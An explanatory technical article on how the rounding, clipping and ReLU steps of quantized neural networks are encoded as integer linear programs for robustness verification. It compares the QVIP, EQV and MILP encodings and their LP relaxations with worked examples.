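# Integer linear programming encodings for verifying quantized neural networks

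## What a quantized network computes and what has to be proved

A quantized neural network represents its weights, inputs and layer outputs as small integers, often of eight bits, instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Engineers quantize networks to save memory and power on embedded devices, some of which have no floating-point hardware. TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch support the conversion, and Tesla's driving chip runs mainly 8-bit networks.

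To verify a network is to prove that it has some property on every input in a given region, or to find an input where the property fails. The usual example is robustness, which for a network that classifies handwritten digits means that no small change to a picture changes the result. Testing cannot establish this because there are too many pictures to try. A picture in MNIST, the standard collection of such digits, has 784 pixels, and if each pixel may move one step up, one step down or not at all, there are up to about 10³⁷⁴ pictures. Integer linear programming avoids testing them one by one. A quantized network consists of integer arithmetic, so each of its steps can be written as linear inequalities over integer variables, and a general-purpose solver such as Gurobi can then solve the whole system. The solver either finds an input that violates the property or proves that none exists.

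### Real numbers as integers

Fixed-point arithmetic uses a fixed number of fractional bits, F, and the integer n represents n/2^F. With F = 4, the unit is 1/16 and 10 represents 0.625. Converting a real number means multiplying it by 2^F, rounding to an integer, and clipping, which replaces a result outside the range of the available bits with the nearest end of that range. Six bits hold 0 to 63 if unsigned and −32 to 31 if signed. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of converting 1.2345 to four signed bits, two of them fractional. Multiplying by 4 gives 4.938, which rounds to 5, and 5 represents 1.25.

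Two such numbers can be added directly if they have the same F. Multiplication changes the scale. If both integers count sixteenths, their product counts 256ths, so the device must divide by 16 (in hardware, shift the bits four places to the right) and round before storing the result in the original format. Every layer of a fixed-point network includes this division.

Deep-learning frameworks use a more flexible scheme with two constants, a scale s and a zero point z. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, write the conversion and its inverse as

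q = round(γ/s + z)  and  γ = s(q − z),

where γ is the real value and q the stored integer. The inverse recovers γ only up to the rounding error. Suppose the outputs of some layer lie between −1 and 4.1. With s = 0.02 and z = 50, the unsigned 8-bit integers 0 to 255 cover exactly that interval: 0 becomes 50, 1.0 becomes 100, and 5.0 would become 300 and therefore clips to 255. Fixed-point is the special case s = 2^−F, z = 0.

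In PyTorch, the weights are usually signed integers, and a layer's inputs and outputs are unsigned. The scales and zero points are set before deployment and stay constant when the network runs. PyTorch's *Quantization* (2019), a documentation page last revised in May 2026, directs users to a separate library, torchao, and announces a plan to delete the older quantization module. Anyone who relies on a verifier built to match the older code will have to check the verifier against the replacement.

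### One layer, step by step

An ordinary layer computes, for each of its neurons, a weighted sum of the incoming values plus a constant called the bias, and passes the result through an activation function. Here that function is ReLU, which replaces negative values by 0. The integer version comes from substituting s(q − z) for every real value. Let s₁ and z₁ be the scale and zero point of the weights, s₂ and z₂ those of the inputs, and s₃ and z₃ those of the outputs. Leaving the bias aside for a moment, the weighted sum becomes

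s₃(y − z₃) = Σ s₁(wᵢ − z₁) · s₂(xᵢ − z₂),

and solving for the stored output y gathers the three scales into one factor, s₁s₂/s₃. Huang and colleagues then break the layer into four steps:

1. *Weighted sum and rescaling.* v = z₃ + (s₁s₂/s₃) · Σ (wᵢ − z₁)(xᵢ − z₂) + b, where b is the stored bias. This v is the pre-activation value, and in general it is not an integer.
2. *Rounding.* Replace v by the nearest integer.
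3. *Clipping.* Force the result into the representable range, 0 to 255 for unsigned 8-bit outputs.
4. *ReLU.* Take the larger of the result and z₃, since z₃ is the stored form of zero.

Everything in the first step except the xᵢ is constant, so v is a linear function of the layer's inputs and a linear solver can handle it directly. The other three steps are only piecewise linear (ReLU has two pieces and rounding has many), and the encodings differ mostly in how they describe the pieces.

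Zhang and colleagues work with fixed-point numbers, where the zero points vanish and the scaling factor is a power of two. They also fold ReLU into the clipping of hidden layers by setting the lower limit of the range to 0. Their running example is small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, a hidden layer of two neurons, an output layer of two neurons and no biases. The weights are signed 6-bit integers, everything else is unsigned 6-bit, and all of them have four fractional bits, so both layers divide by 16. The real input (0.616, 0.114) becomes (10, 2), and the network computes:

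| Neuron | Weighted sum | Divided by 16 | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden h₁ | 9·10 − 20·2 = 50 | 3.125 | 3 |
| Hidden h₂ | 24·10 + 17·2 = 274 | 17.125 | 17 |
| Output y₁ | 12·3 + 5·17 = 121 | 7.5625 | 8 |
| Output y₂ | 13·3 + 7·17 = 158 | 9.875 | 10 |

The paper's constraints for this network give the weight from h₂ to y₁ as 10 instead of 5, apparently by mistake. With 10, the first output would be 206/16, which rounds to 13, but the paper's result is 8. A weight of 5 gives 8 and also fits the original real-valued network's output of (0.499, 0.640). Divided by 16, the quantized outputs are 0.5 and 0.625, so quantization loses little accuracy here, and the second output is larger in both versions.

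The input (10, 2) triggers no clipping. For the input (2, 10), the sum for h₁ is 18 − 200 = −182 and the rounded quotient is −11, so the network clips it and stores 0.

Other papers use different rounding rules. Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022), in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, always round down after the weighted sum, as a right shift does, so the toy network would output (7, 9) instead of (8, 10). The layer formula in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, by Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, drops the fractional part of the weighted sum before adding the bias. Which convention is correct depends on the device, because a proof applies to a device only if the encoding rounds the same way.

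### The property and its negation

A classifier assigns each input to the class with the largest output. It is *locally robust* at an input u for an attack radius r if every input that differs from u by at most r integer steps in each coordinate receives the same class as u. Because this property is defined for one input and one radius, a network may be robust at one image but not at another.

For the toy network at (10, 2) with radius 4, the first coordinate runs from 6 to 14 and the second from 0 to 6, because an unsigned input cannot go below 0. For all 63 of these inputs, the weighted sum for h₂ is at least 24·6 = 144, so h₂ is at least 9. Before rounding, y₂ exceeds y₁ by (h₁ + 2h₂)/16, which is at least 18/16. Rounding cannot make two values equal if they differ by more than one, and both outputs stay well below the upper limit of 63, so the network chooses the second class for every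 input and is robust at radius 4.

At radius 8 it is not, because the input (2, 0) is a counterexample. It gives hidden values (1, 3) and outputs of 1.6875 and 2.125 before rounding. Both outputs round to 2, and Zhang and colleagues break ties in favour of the first class, so the class changes. With the same weights and no rounding, the outputs are about 1.78 and 2.23 in the same units and the second class still has the larger output, so the failure comes entirely from the integer arithmetic.

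Robustness is one instance of a more general form. Let φ describe the allowed inputs, N the network and ψ the required behaviour of the output. The claim to prove is

for every x: if φ(x), then ψ(N(x)).

In words, no allowed input violates the property. This form covers properties such as robustness and safety limits on a controller's output. Giacobbe and colleagues allow one statement to include several networks, or several copies of the same network. They use this to compute the largest gap in predicted grades between two students who are identical except for gender.

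A statement about every x is awkward for a solver, because solvers search for single solutions. The remedy is to negate it. The claim is false exactly when there exist an x and a y such that

φ(x), y = N(x), and not ψ(y).

We need to decide whether these constraints are feasible, meaning that they have a common solution. If they are infeasible, the property holds for every allowed input. Otherwise, the x in any solution is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network. For the toy network at radius 4, the constraints are 6 ≤ x₁ ≤ 14 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 6, the arithmetic of the two layers, and y₁ ≥ y₂. The argument above proves that this system is infeasible.

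### What the solver does

A linear program is a set of linear equations and inequalities over real variables, often with a linear quantity to maximise. Algorithms can solve linear programs in polynomial time, and practical solvers can handle very large ones. An integer linear program (ILP) has the same kinds of constraints but requires all variables to take whole-number values. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) requires this of only some variables. Integer variables can express decisions. For example, a variable restricted to 0 or 1 can record whether a neuron has reached the upper end of its range. These solvers are usually used for optimisation, but Mistry and colleagues use theirs only to test feasibility.

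The integer requirement makes these problems hard, so solvers begin by dropping it. The result is the LP relaxation, an ordinary linear program whose solutions include all the integer solutions and usually many others. If the relaxation is infeasible, so is the original problem. If the solver finds a solution to the relaxation in whole numbers, it also solves the original problem. Usually some variable is fractional, say h₁ = 3.4. The solver then splits the problem into two branches, one with h₁ ≤ 3 and one with h₁ ≥ 4, and solves the relaxation of each. Together the branches contain every integer solution. This method, called branch and bound, keeps splitting and discards a branch as soon as its relaxation is infeasible. How early that happens depends on how closely the relaxation follows the integer constraints, and two encodings with the same integer solutions can have very different relaxations.

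A verification method is *sound* if every proof it reports is right, and *complete* if it can in principle settle every case. An exact ILP encoding with a correct solver is both. Interval analysis, which computes only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, is sound but incomplete, because the bounds may be too wide to decide the question. A search that follows gradients towards a misclassification often finds counterexamples quickly, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Completeness does not guarantee a short running time, and in practice a complete method fails by exceeding its time limit.

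*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that the verification problem is NP-complete for networks with fixed arithmetic precision. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but an algorithm that quickly found one whenever one existed would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Verification with exact rational arithmetic is also NP-complete, so quantization does not change the problem's complexity class. An earlier proof of PSPACE-hardness had suggested that quantized networks were harder to verify, since PSPACE contains NP and is probably larger. Alsmann and colleagues attribute that result to the specification language, which could describe inputs and outputs bit by bit, rather than to quantization itself.

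### Why a proof about the real-valued network is not enough

Verifiers for real-valued networks are older and more numerous, but a property proved before quantization may not hold for the integer version. Mistry and colleagues give an example in which a network's first input is between 2.09375 and 3 and its second is between 0.5 and 1. In real arithmetic, the network satisfies the required property that its output is at least 2.09375 for all these inputs. When converted to fixed-point with four fractional bits, the same network can output 2.0625.

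The error arises when the input is converted, before the first layer. The smallest permitted value of the first input, 2.09375, is 33.5 sixteenths. The fixed-point format can only store whole sixteenths, so the conversion rounds down to 33, which represents 2.0625 and is below the bound that the real-valued proof relied on. The hidden layer adds no new error, because its stored weights of 16 and −16 represent 1 and −1, and the division by 16 leaves no remainder. The output falls short by only 1/32, and the property had no margin to begin with, but a proof is supposed to cover such edge cases. The example also explains why Mistry and colleagues state properties over real inputs and outputs and make both conversions part of what the solver checks. A controller receives real measurements from its sensors, and the engineers who write the specification think in those units.

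More bits do not always make a quantized network more robust. Rounding 5/16 to the nearest value with one, two and three fractional bits gives 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8, so the result falls and then rises as precision increases. Giacobbe and colleagues build a small network whose robustness depends on this rounding. Around one input, the versions with one and three fractional bits are robust, while the version with two can be attacked. Around another input, only the version with two is robust. They also tested an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons, quantized to between 6 and 10 bits. Reluplex, a verifier for real-valued networks, gave incorrect results for the quantized versions, and did so more often as the number of bits fell.

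One could instead verify the real-valued network and separately bound how far the quantized network's outputs can differ from its outputs. Zhang and colleagues argue against this indirect route because the available methods for bounding the difference between two networks were incomplete and could raise false alarms even when the original was robust. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) has since supplied a complete method for that bound. It does not remove the second objection that a network can fail to be robust in real arithmetic but be robust once quantized, in which case no robustness proof exists for the original.

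### From one bit to many

The first exact methods dealt with binarized networks, the extreme case in which weights and activations have one bit each. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska et al., 2017) translated the problem into a Boolean formula for a SAT solver, a program that searches for truth values that satisfy the formula. Integer programming for these networks is still an active subject. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) gives a formulation in which the solver chooses which wrong class to target, instead of solving a separate problem for each class.

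In 2020, Giacobbe and colleagues published the first complete method for networks with several bits per number. They wrote the arithmetic as a formula over bit-vectors (machine words of fixed width) and gave it to an SMT solver, which handles formulas over such data types. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić made the formulas smaller by first computing an interval for each neuron's value and removing cases that could not occur.

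Two groups turned to integer programming in 2022. In August, Mistry and colleagues published an encoding, citing the poor scalability of the SMT methods. Their main technical problem was expressing shifting and rounding as inequalities, because MILP solvers have no operation for either. In October, Zhang and colleagues presented QVIP, whose pure integer encoding treats each neuron as a step function and assigns a 0-1 variable to every value the neuron can output. Both encodings assume fixed-point numbers. A third encoding, in Huang and colleagues' tool EQV, extends the approach to scales and zero points so that it applies to networks quantized with PyTorch. It also avoids the real-valued variables of the first encoding and the long lists of 0-1 variables of the second.

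## Clipping, ReLU and fused layers

Clipping a neuron's rounded value x takes one maximum and one minimum:

clip(x) = min(ub, max(lb, x)),

where lb and ub are the lowest and highest storable values. ReLU is a maximum too, so constraints for max and min cover everything that an ordinary layer does after rounding.

The two clipping limits have to match the device's. For signed numbers of B bits they are −2^(B−1) and 2^(B−1) − 1, so eight bits hold −128 to 127. Mistry and colleagues give this formula, but both of their worked examples clip 8-bit numbers to [−256, 255], a range that needs nine bits. The error doesn't change either example's result, because the values are small. In a verifier, the same error would make the model keep a value of 200 where the device stores 127.

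### Max and min as linear constraints

Linear inequalities can easily force z to be at least x and at least some constant c. To make z equal to the larger of the two, the solver also needs a way to choose between them, and the usual device is a pair of 0-1 variables with a large constant M. In the version that Huang and colleagues use, z = max(x, c) becomes

- δ₁ + δ₂ = 1
- z ≥ x and z ≥ c
- z ≤ x + M·δ₂
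- z ≤ c + M·δ₁

Suppose δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ = 0. The third line becomes z ≤ x. Combined with z ≥ x, this gives z = x, so z ≥ c implies x ≥ c. The last line becomes z ≤ c + M, which has no effect if M is large enough. If instead δ₁ = 0 and δ₂ = 1, the last line becomes z ≤ c and the third has no effect for large enough M, so z = c and x ≤ c. Huang and colleagues also list x ≤ c + M·δ₁, but this already follows from z ≥ x and the last line.

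M must be at least as large as any gap it has to cover. If x can reach 300, c is 0 and M is 200, the last line forbids every x above 200. The solver then excludes those inputs and may report a proof even if one of them is a counterexample.

Mistry and colleagues write the maximum slightly differently. They require z ≥ x only when δ₂ = 0, through the inequality z ≥ x − M·δ₂. The integer solutions are the same, but the LP relaxation is weaker. For example, when c = 0, x = 200 and M = 1000, setting δ₂ to 0.2 satisfies all their constraints with z = 0, which the unconditional z ≥ x rules out.

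A minimum needs nothing new, since min(ub, t) = −max(−ub, −t).

### ReLU merges into the clip

With scales and zero points, ReLU is a maximum with z₃, the stored form of zero. As long as z₃ lies between lb and ub,

max(z₃, min(ub, max(lb, x))) = min(ub, max(z₃, x)).

Both sides equal z₃ when x is below z₃, x when x is between z₃ and ub, and ub when x is above ub. The ReLU can therefore be removed by raising the clip's lower limit to z₃. Quantization software merges the two operations this way to save computation on the device, and Huang and colleagues do the same in their constraints.

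Mistry and colleagues keep the ReLU separate, which means three max or min operations per hidden neuron, with six 0-1 variables and three variables for the intermediate results. The merged form needs four and two. In a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, one of the sizes they tested, merging would remove 1,024 of the 0-1 variables and 512 others. (Replacing δ₂ by 1 − δ₁ halves the number of 0-1 variables in either version.)

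Many neurons need even fewer 0-1 variables. If a neuron's bounds show that x always stays between the two limits, then y = x and the neuron needs none. If x can pass only the upper limit, only the minimum has to be encoded. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) states the corresponding rule for real-valued networks: only unstable ReLUs, those whose input can have either sign, get a 0-1 variable. Mistry and colleagues left this simplification to future work. In *QEBVerif*, Zhang and colleagues used intervals to shrink an earlier MILP encoding that did not use them.

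### What the size of M does to the relaxation

Any sufficiently large M gives the same integer solutions, but the LP relaxation depends heavily on M. For example, suppose a neuron's rounded value x ranges from −40 to 300 and its output is clipped to [0, 255]. The clipping can be encoded in two steps, t = max(0, x) and then y = min(255, t), with y declared to lie between 0 and 255.

Suppose M = 1,000,000 and x = −40, so the correct output is 0. The relaxation may set δ₁ to 0.000255. Then t ≤ M·δ₁ allows t = 255, and t ≤ x + M·δ₂ allows almost a million, so y can be 255. Raising δ₁ from 0 to 0.000255 is therefore enough to let the output move from one end of its range to the other. *On Handling Indicator Constraints in Mixed Integer Programming* (Belotti, Bonami et al., 2015) describes this as the well-known drawback of big-M constraints and adds that it causes numerical problems, because a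 solver may accept such a small fraction as zero.

The neuron's own bounds supply much smaller constants, and each inequality can have its own. When x is negative, t exceeds it by at most 40, and t never exceeds 300:

t ≤ x + 40·δ₂,  t ≤ 300·δ₁.

For the minimum, t exceeds 255 by at most 45, and y falls short of 255 by at most 255. With two more switches that add up to 1, this gives

y ≥ t − 45·δ₄,  y ≥ 255 − 255·δ₃.

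The table shows which outputs the relaxation permits for four values of x. The middle case uses M = 300 throughout, the smallest single constant valid for this neuron.

| x | Correct output | M = 1,000,000 | M = 300 | Separate constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0 | 0 to 255 | 0 to 130 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 255 | 0 to 150 | 0 to 35.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 to 255 | 27.5 to 200 | 85 to 123.5 |
| 300 | 255 | 0 to 255 | 127.5 to 255 | 255 |

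With the huge M, the relaxation provides no information about this neuron. To prove that y stays below 150 when x is 100, the solver would have to branch, whereas with separate constants the first linear program proves this. Branching on one neuron takes little computation, but a network has hundreds of such neurons, and the number of branches multiplies with each neuron the solver branches on.

The upper limits in the last column come from eliminating the switch. The two inequalities for t require δ₁ ≥ t/300 and δ₁ ≤ (x + 40 − t)/40, and such a δ₁ exists only if t ≤ 300(x + 40)/340. In general, for a ReLU whose input lies between l < 0 and u > 0,

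t ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

Together with t ≥ 0 and t ≥ x, this line encloses a triangle. Gokavarapu (2025) proves in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* that the relaxed big-M constraints with true bounds describe exactly this triangle. It is the smallest convex region containing the graph of the function, so linear constraints cannot be tighter for a ReLU considered as a function of x alone. The relaxation of the clip in the example is slightly larger than the clip's smallest convex region because the encoding treats the two halves of the clip separately. At x = 100, the relaxation allows values up to 123.5, while the smallest convex region would stop at 121.0.

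No choice of M can remove a larger loss, which arises because the big-M constraints use only the weighted sum x and not the layer's individual inputs. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a ReLU applied to x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, with both inputs between 0 and 1. At the point (1, 0) the sum is −0.5 and the output y is 0, but the relaxation with the best possible constants allows y to be 0.25. The inequality y ≤ 0.5·x₂ holds at every true solution and excludes that value, but it involves an individual input, so it cannot be derived from constraints on the sum alone. The error can become arbitrarily large as inputs are added or their ranges widen. Anderson and colleagues derive a family of such inequalities and add them where the current relaxed solution violates one, which reduced Gurobi's solving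 time on real-valued MNIST classifiers by orders of magnitude. They also treat the clipped ReLU, which a fused quantized layer applies after rounding. Because rounding comes between the weighted sum and the clip, their inequalities would have to be loosened by half a rounding step to apply to such a layer.

Evidence from outside neural networks also suggests improving the bounds. Belotti and colleagues tested solvers on 23 classification problems with big-M switches, with a limit of one hour per problem. CPLEX, a leading commercial solver, finished none. Couenne, a solver for nonlinear problems, finished 22, starting from a nonlinear formulation that it converts internally into big-M constraints. They traced Couenne's advantage to aggressive tightening of variable bounds during the search. By the time the journal version, *On handling indicator constraints in mixed integer programming* (2016),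 appeared, IBM had built one of their tightening methods into CPLEX.

### Indicator constraints

Solvers also accept conditions of the form "if δ = 1, then this linear constraint holds", known as indicator constraints. Mistry and colleagues give this as an alternative to big-M for z = max(x, c):

- δ = 1 exactly when x > c
- if δ = 0, then z = c
- if δ = 1, then z = x

No M appears, but Gurobi does not accept the first line as written because the solver does not support strict inequalities. A Gurobi support article builds such a condition from two big-M constraints and a small margin ε. For integers, a margin of 1 is exact. The maximum does not need a strict inequality, since it is enough to require x ≥ c when δ = 1 and x ≤ c when δ = 0. If x = c, both values of δ are allowed and both give z = c.

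How the solver handles a conditional constraint matters more than the notation. Gurobi's Tobias Achterberg explained the solver's method in answer to a question from Mlika Zoubeir (2016), *How to transform a big M into an SOS constraint in Gurobi?* To enforce a constraint such as z ≤ x only when a binary variable δ is 1, Gurobi adds a slack variable s ≥ 0, writes z − s ≤ x, and requires that at least one of δ and s be zero, which is a special-ordered set of type 1 (SOS1). When δ = 1, the slack must be 0 and the original constraint holds, while δ = 0 lets the slack absorb any violation. The LP relaxation omits the SOS1 condition. Gurobi enforces it by branching, unless it can derive a small enough M from the bounds in the model and convert the condition into a big-M constraint.

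Until the solver branches, an unconverted indicator therefore constrains the neuron about as much as an infinite M would. Gurobi treats its built-in max and min constraints similarly. According to *Constraints*, a page of its manual, Gurobi converts them into slack variables, 0-1 variables and SOS1 conditions, although it may simplify them if the rest of the model already forces part of the relationship.

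Indicators are most useful when no good bound is known, and *Indicator Constraints*, by the modelling-software maker AIMMS, advises against them when the big-M form causes no trouble. In a quantized network, every layer's inputs have a fixed range and the weights are constants, so adding up the worst case for each term always gives a finite interval for x. Big-M constraints with constants from that interval, or from a tighter one, are therefore the natural choice.

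### Batch normalization, convolution and max pooling

Batch normalization rescales a layer's values with statistics gathered in training. Once training ends, these statistics are constants, and the operation on a value v is

γ(v − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

Batch normalization is linear in its input v. Since v = Wx + b is linear in x, the two steps combine into one layer with weights W′ = gW and bias b′ = g(b − μ) + β, where g = γ/√(σ² + ε). The normalization then adds no variables or constraints.

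An exact encoding has to account for whether g is merged into the weights before or after quantization. Suppose a weight is 0.4, g is 2 and the weights have four fractional bits. Merging first gives 0.8, which scales to 12.8 and rounds to 13. Quantizing first scales 0.4 to 6.4, which rounds to 6 and then doubles to 12. Quantization software merges first, so an encoder has to read its weights from the merged, quantized model.

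A convolutional layer computes the same small weighted sum at many positions of an image. For a linear solver, it is an ordinary layer in which most weights are 0 and the others repeat. The larger of the two convolutional networks tested by Huang and colleagues has four 4×4 filters, which move two pixels at a time over a 28×28 image padded with a one-pixel border. This gives 14 × 14 × 4 = 784 neurons with at most 16 inputs each, whereas a dense layer of the same size would have 784 inputs per neuron. The border pixels are constants equal to the stored form of zero.

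Max pooling replaces each small window of values by the largest one. For a 2×2 window the constraints extend those for two values:

- δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + δ₄ = 1
- z ≥ xᵢ for each i
- z ≤ xᵢ + M(1 − δᵢ) for each i

The δᵢ that equals 1 marks the largest value. This encoding uses four 0-1 variables, while three pairwise maxima would use six. Taking the maximum adds no rounding if all four values have the same scale and zero point, because the largest stored integer then represents the largest real value.

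An encoder can save more by taking the maximum before rounding and clipping. Rounding and clipping never reverse the order of two numbers, so the largest of four rounded and clipped values is the same as the largest pre-activation value, rounded and clipped once. In the network above, with windows that do not overlap, this would leave 196 rounding and clipping steps instead of 784. Each window still requires encoding the maximum of four linear functions, for which Anderson and colleagues also derive strong formulations.

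### Wrap-around overflow

Some hardware wraps results that are too large instead of clipping them. In two's complement arithmetic, the standard representation of signed integers, such a result loses its top bits and reappears at the other end of the range, so in eight bits 127 + 1 gives −128. Wrap-around is easier to encode than clipping, although Mistry and colleagues chose clipping partly because MILP solvers have no operation for wrap-around and they thought it would be difficult to encode accurately.

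*Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026), which trains networks to stay clear of such overflows, defines the wrapped value as

y = ((x − lb) mod 2^B) + lb.

Taking a remainder means subtracting a whole number of multiples, so (x − lb) mod 2^B equals x − lb − 2^B·k for some integer k. Substituting this cancels lb and leaves

y = x − 2^B·k,  lb ≤ y ≤ ub,  k an integer.

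These constraints are exact. The range from lb to ub contains 2^B consecutive integers, and changing k by 1 moves y by 2^B, so exactly one k puts y inside the range. They need one integer variable, one equation and two bounds, compared with four 0-1 variables for a clip. Mistry and colleagues had already used the necessary idea in their encoding of a right shift, which also finds the integer quotient of a division but keeps that quotient instead of the remainder.

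The wrap-around encoding has a weak relaxation. If the same neuron, with x from −40 to 300, wraps into 0 to 255, then k is −1, 0 or 1. At x = 100 the correct output is 100, but the relaxation allows fractional k, so k ≈ 0.39 gives y = 0 and k ≈ −0.61 gives y = 255. Every output in between is also possible, as with the huge M, but here better constants would not help. The function's graph contains (0, 0) and (256, 0), as well as (−1, 255) and (255, 255), so any convex region around it must contain both (100, 0) and (100, 255). A convex region can follow a clip closely because a clip has no jumps. For wrap-around, the solver has to branch on k, and once k is fixed, y is a linear function of x. If the neuron's bounds rule out overflow, k is 0 from the start and the solver does not need to branch on it.

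Wraparound matters in practice because designers can save hardware by adding up the weighted sum in a narrow register. *WrapNet* (2020) reports that about 11% of neurons overflowed in an image classifier with one-bit weights, 3-bit activations and 8-bit registers, and proposes training networks to tolerate overflow. The encoding needs only one k even if the sum wraps several times, because the result depends only on the total. If the register instead clips after every addition, the encoding needs a clip for each term.

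### Activation functions with curves

The constraints above handle any activation function made of straight pieces, including leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0. Mistry and colleagues exclude sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent, which are curved.

Newer versions of Gurobi accept the logistic function (the sigmoid), and the hyperbolic tangent is a rescaled sigmoid. The solver can replace the curve with straight pieces before the search, or refine an approximation during it. A proof based on the first method applies to the approximation, not to the network. Using one approximation below the curve and one above, and letting the output lie anywhere between them, makes the method sound but incomplete. The second method can be very accurate, but according to the manual it makes the search much less efficient.

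If an integer network stores both the input and the output of its sigmoid in eight bits, the sigmoid is a step function given by a table with 256 entries. In *QVIP*, Zhang and colleagues prove that their constraints encode any such step function exactly. They apply the constraints only to clipped ReLU, but the same constraints would also encode a quantized sigmoid, with one 0-1 variable for each step.

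## QVIP: one Boolean variable for each output value

A neuron with a 6-bit output can produce only 64 values, the integers from 0 to 63. As its pre-activation value rises, the output stays at 0, then increases one unit at a time until it reaches 63, where it stays. Rounding and clipping together therefore form a step function with 64 steps. QVIP encodes this function with one Boolean (0-1) variable per step, so it needs no separate constraints for rounding or for the maximum and minimum operations used in clipping.

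### The four constraints

Let p be the neuron's pre-activation value, y its output, and t₁, …, tₖ the storable outputs in increasing order. With rounding to the nearest integer, the output moves from tᵢ to the next value at the threshold aᵢ = tᵢ + 0.5. The bottom step has no left end and the top step has no right end, so Zhang and colleagues set a₀ = −M and aₖ = M, where M is larger than p can ever be in absolute value. The Boolean vᵢ should be 1 exactly when p lies on step i. Four constraints achieve this:

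- v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ = 1
- y = t₁v₁ + t₂v₂ + … + tₖvₖ
- p < a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ
- p ≥ a₀v₁ + a₁v₂ + … + aₖ₋₁vₖ

For the first hidden neuron of the toy network, p is (9x₁ − 20x₂)/16 and the outputs are 0 to 63, which gives

- v₁ + v₂ + … + v₆₄ = 1
- h₁ = 0·v₁ + 1·v₂ + … + 63·v₆₄
- (9x₁ − 20x₂)/16 < 0.5v₁ + 1.5v₂ + … + 62.5v₆₃ + M·v₆₄
- (9x₁ − 20x₂)/16 ≥ −M·v₁ + 0.5v₂ + … + 62.5v₆₄

The input (10, 2) gives p = 3.125. Setting v₄ = 1 satisfies every constraint, because then h₁ = 3 and the last two lines require 2.5 ≤ p < 3.5. No other choice works. For example, v₅ = 1 would require p ≥ 3.5. The input (2, 10) gives p = −11.375. Only v₁ = 1 is possible, since the bottom step covers all values from −M up to 0.5, and the output is 0, which is correct.

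The same reasoning proves that the encoding is exact. Suppose the four constraints hold. Every vᵢ is 0 or 1, so the first constraint makes exactly one of them 1. The other three then reduce to y = tᵢ and aᵢ₋₁ ≤ p < aᵢ, and tᵢ is the rounded and clipped value of every p in that interval. Conversely, the k intervals cover the range from −M to M without overlapping, so every p lies in exactly one of them, and setting the corresponding Boolean to 1 satisfies all four constraints. Each input to the layer therefore has exactly one solution, in which y is the neuron's true output.

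As in the toy example, Zhang and colleagues replace p with the weighted sum, which removes the only real-valued variable and leaves a pure ILP. Gurobi needs the strict inequality rewritten with a small margin. The half-open intervals round halves up, so 1.5 becomes 2. For a device that always rounds down, the same constraints work with thresholds at whole numbers, aᵢ = tᵢ + 1.

### How the encoding grows

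Each neuron needs four constraints, k Booleans and one integer variable for its output. The toy network has four neurons after the input layer, so its encoding has 16 constraints and 262 variables, of which 256 are Boolean, four are neuron outputs and two are inputs.

Each added bit doubles the number of Booleans but does not change the number of constraints. The smallest network in Zhang and colleagues' experiments has 64 hidden neurons and 10 output neurons. Its full encoding has 1,184 Booleans with 4-bit outputs and 75,776 with 10-bit outputs. Both versions have 296 constraints, but the constraints are longer with 10-bit outputs because every Boolean of a neuron appears in them.

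QVIP rarely gives the solver the full encoding, because interval analysis first removes the Boolean variables for output values that cannot occur. For h₁ at attack radius 4, nine of the 64 Boolean variables remain. By comparison, the fused max-and-min encoding of the clip uses four 0-1 variables regardless of the number of bits.

### What the relaxation allows

In the LP relaxation, the vᵢ can be fractions. They act as weights that add up to 1, and y is the weighted average of the storable outputs. Suppose for now that all the weight is on steps between the top and the bottom one. Since aᵢ = tᵢ + 0.5, the sum of the aᵢvᵢ is y + 0.5, and the sum of the aᵢ₋₁vᵢ is y − 0.5. The last two constraints then reduce to

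y − 0.5 ≤ p ≤ y + 0.5,

however the solver distributes the weights.

The same band is available without any Booleans. In EQV, Huang and colleagues encode rounding by declaring an integer variable r and requiring

r − p ≤ 0.5  and  p − r ≤ 0.5 − ε,

where the small constant ε decides ties. Dropping the integer requirement leaves r within half a unit of p. Away from the clipping limits, QVIP's Booleans therefore make the relaxation no tighter than two inequalities do.

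The top and bottom steps are longer than the others, which widens the band:

p ≤ y + 0.5 + (aₖ − tₖ − 0.5)·vₖ
p ≥ y − 0.5 − (t₁ − 0.5 − a₀)·v₁

When the end values are −M and M, a tiny weight on either end step makes the band very wide. At attack radius 4, the toy neuron h₁ has p between −4.125 and 7.875 and possible outputs 0 to 8. For the input (10, 2), the correct output is 3, but with M = 1,000 the relaxation allows any output from 0.02 to 7.97. The upper value comes from putting 0.4% of the weight on the bottom step and the rest on the top one. Zhang and colleagues' constraints for this case still contain M, even though the interval analysis has already found finite bounds. Replacing −M with −4.125 and M with 7.875 narrows the permitted outputs to between 2.6 and 5.0.

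With the neuron's true bounds as end values, the relaxation is as tight as possible for p and y because the four constraints describe the convex hull of the staircase, the smallest convex region containing it. Each point in the hull is an average, with weights vᵢ, of one point from each step, where the point on step i has height tᵢ and horizontal position pᵢ between aᵢ₋₁ and aᵢ. The average height is the sum of the tᵢvᵢ, which is y. The average position can take any value from the sum of the aᵢ₋₁vᵢ to the sum of the aᵢvᵢ. The four constraints impose these same conditions once the relaxation treats < as ≤.

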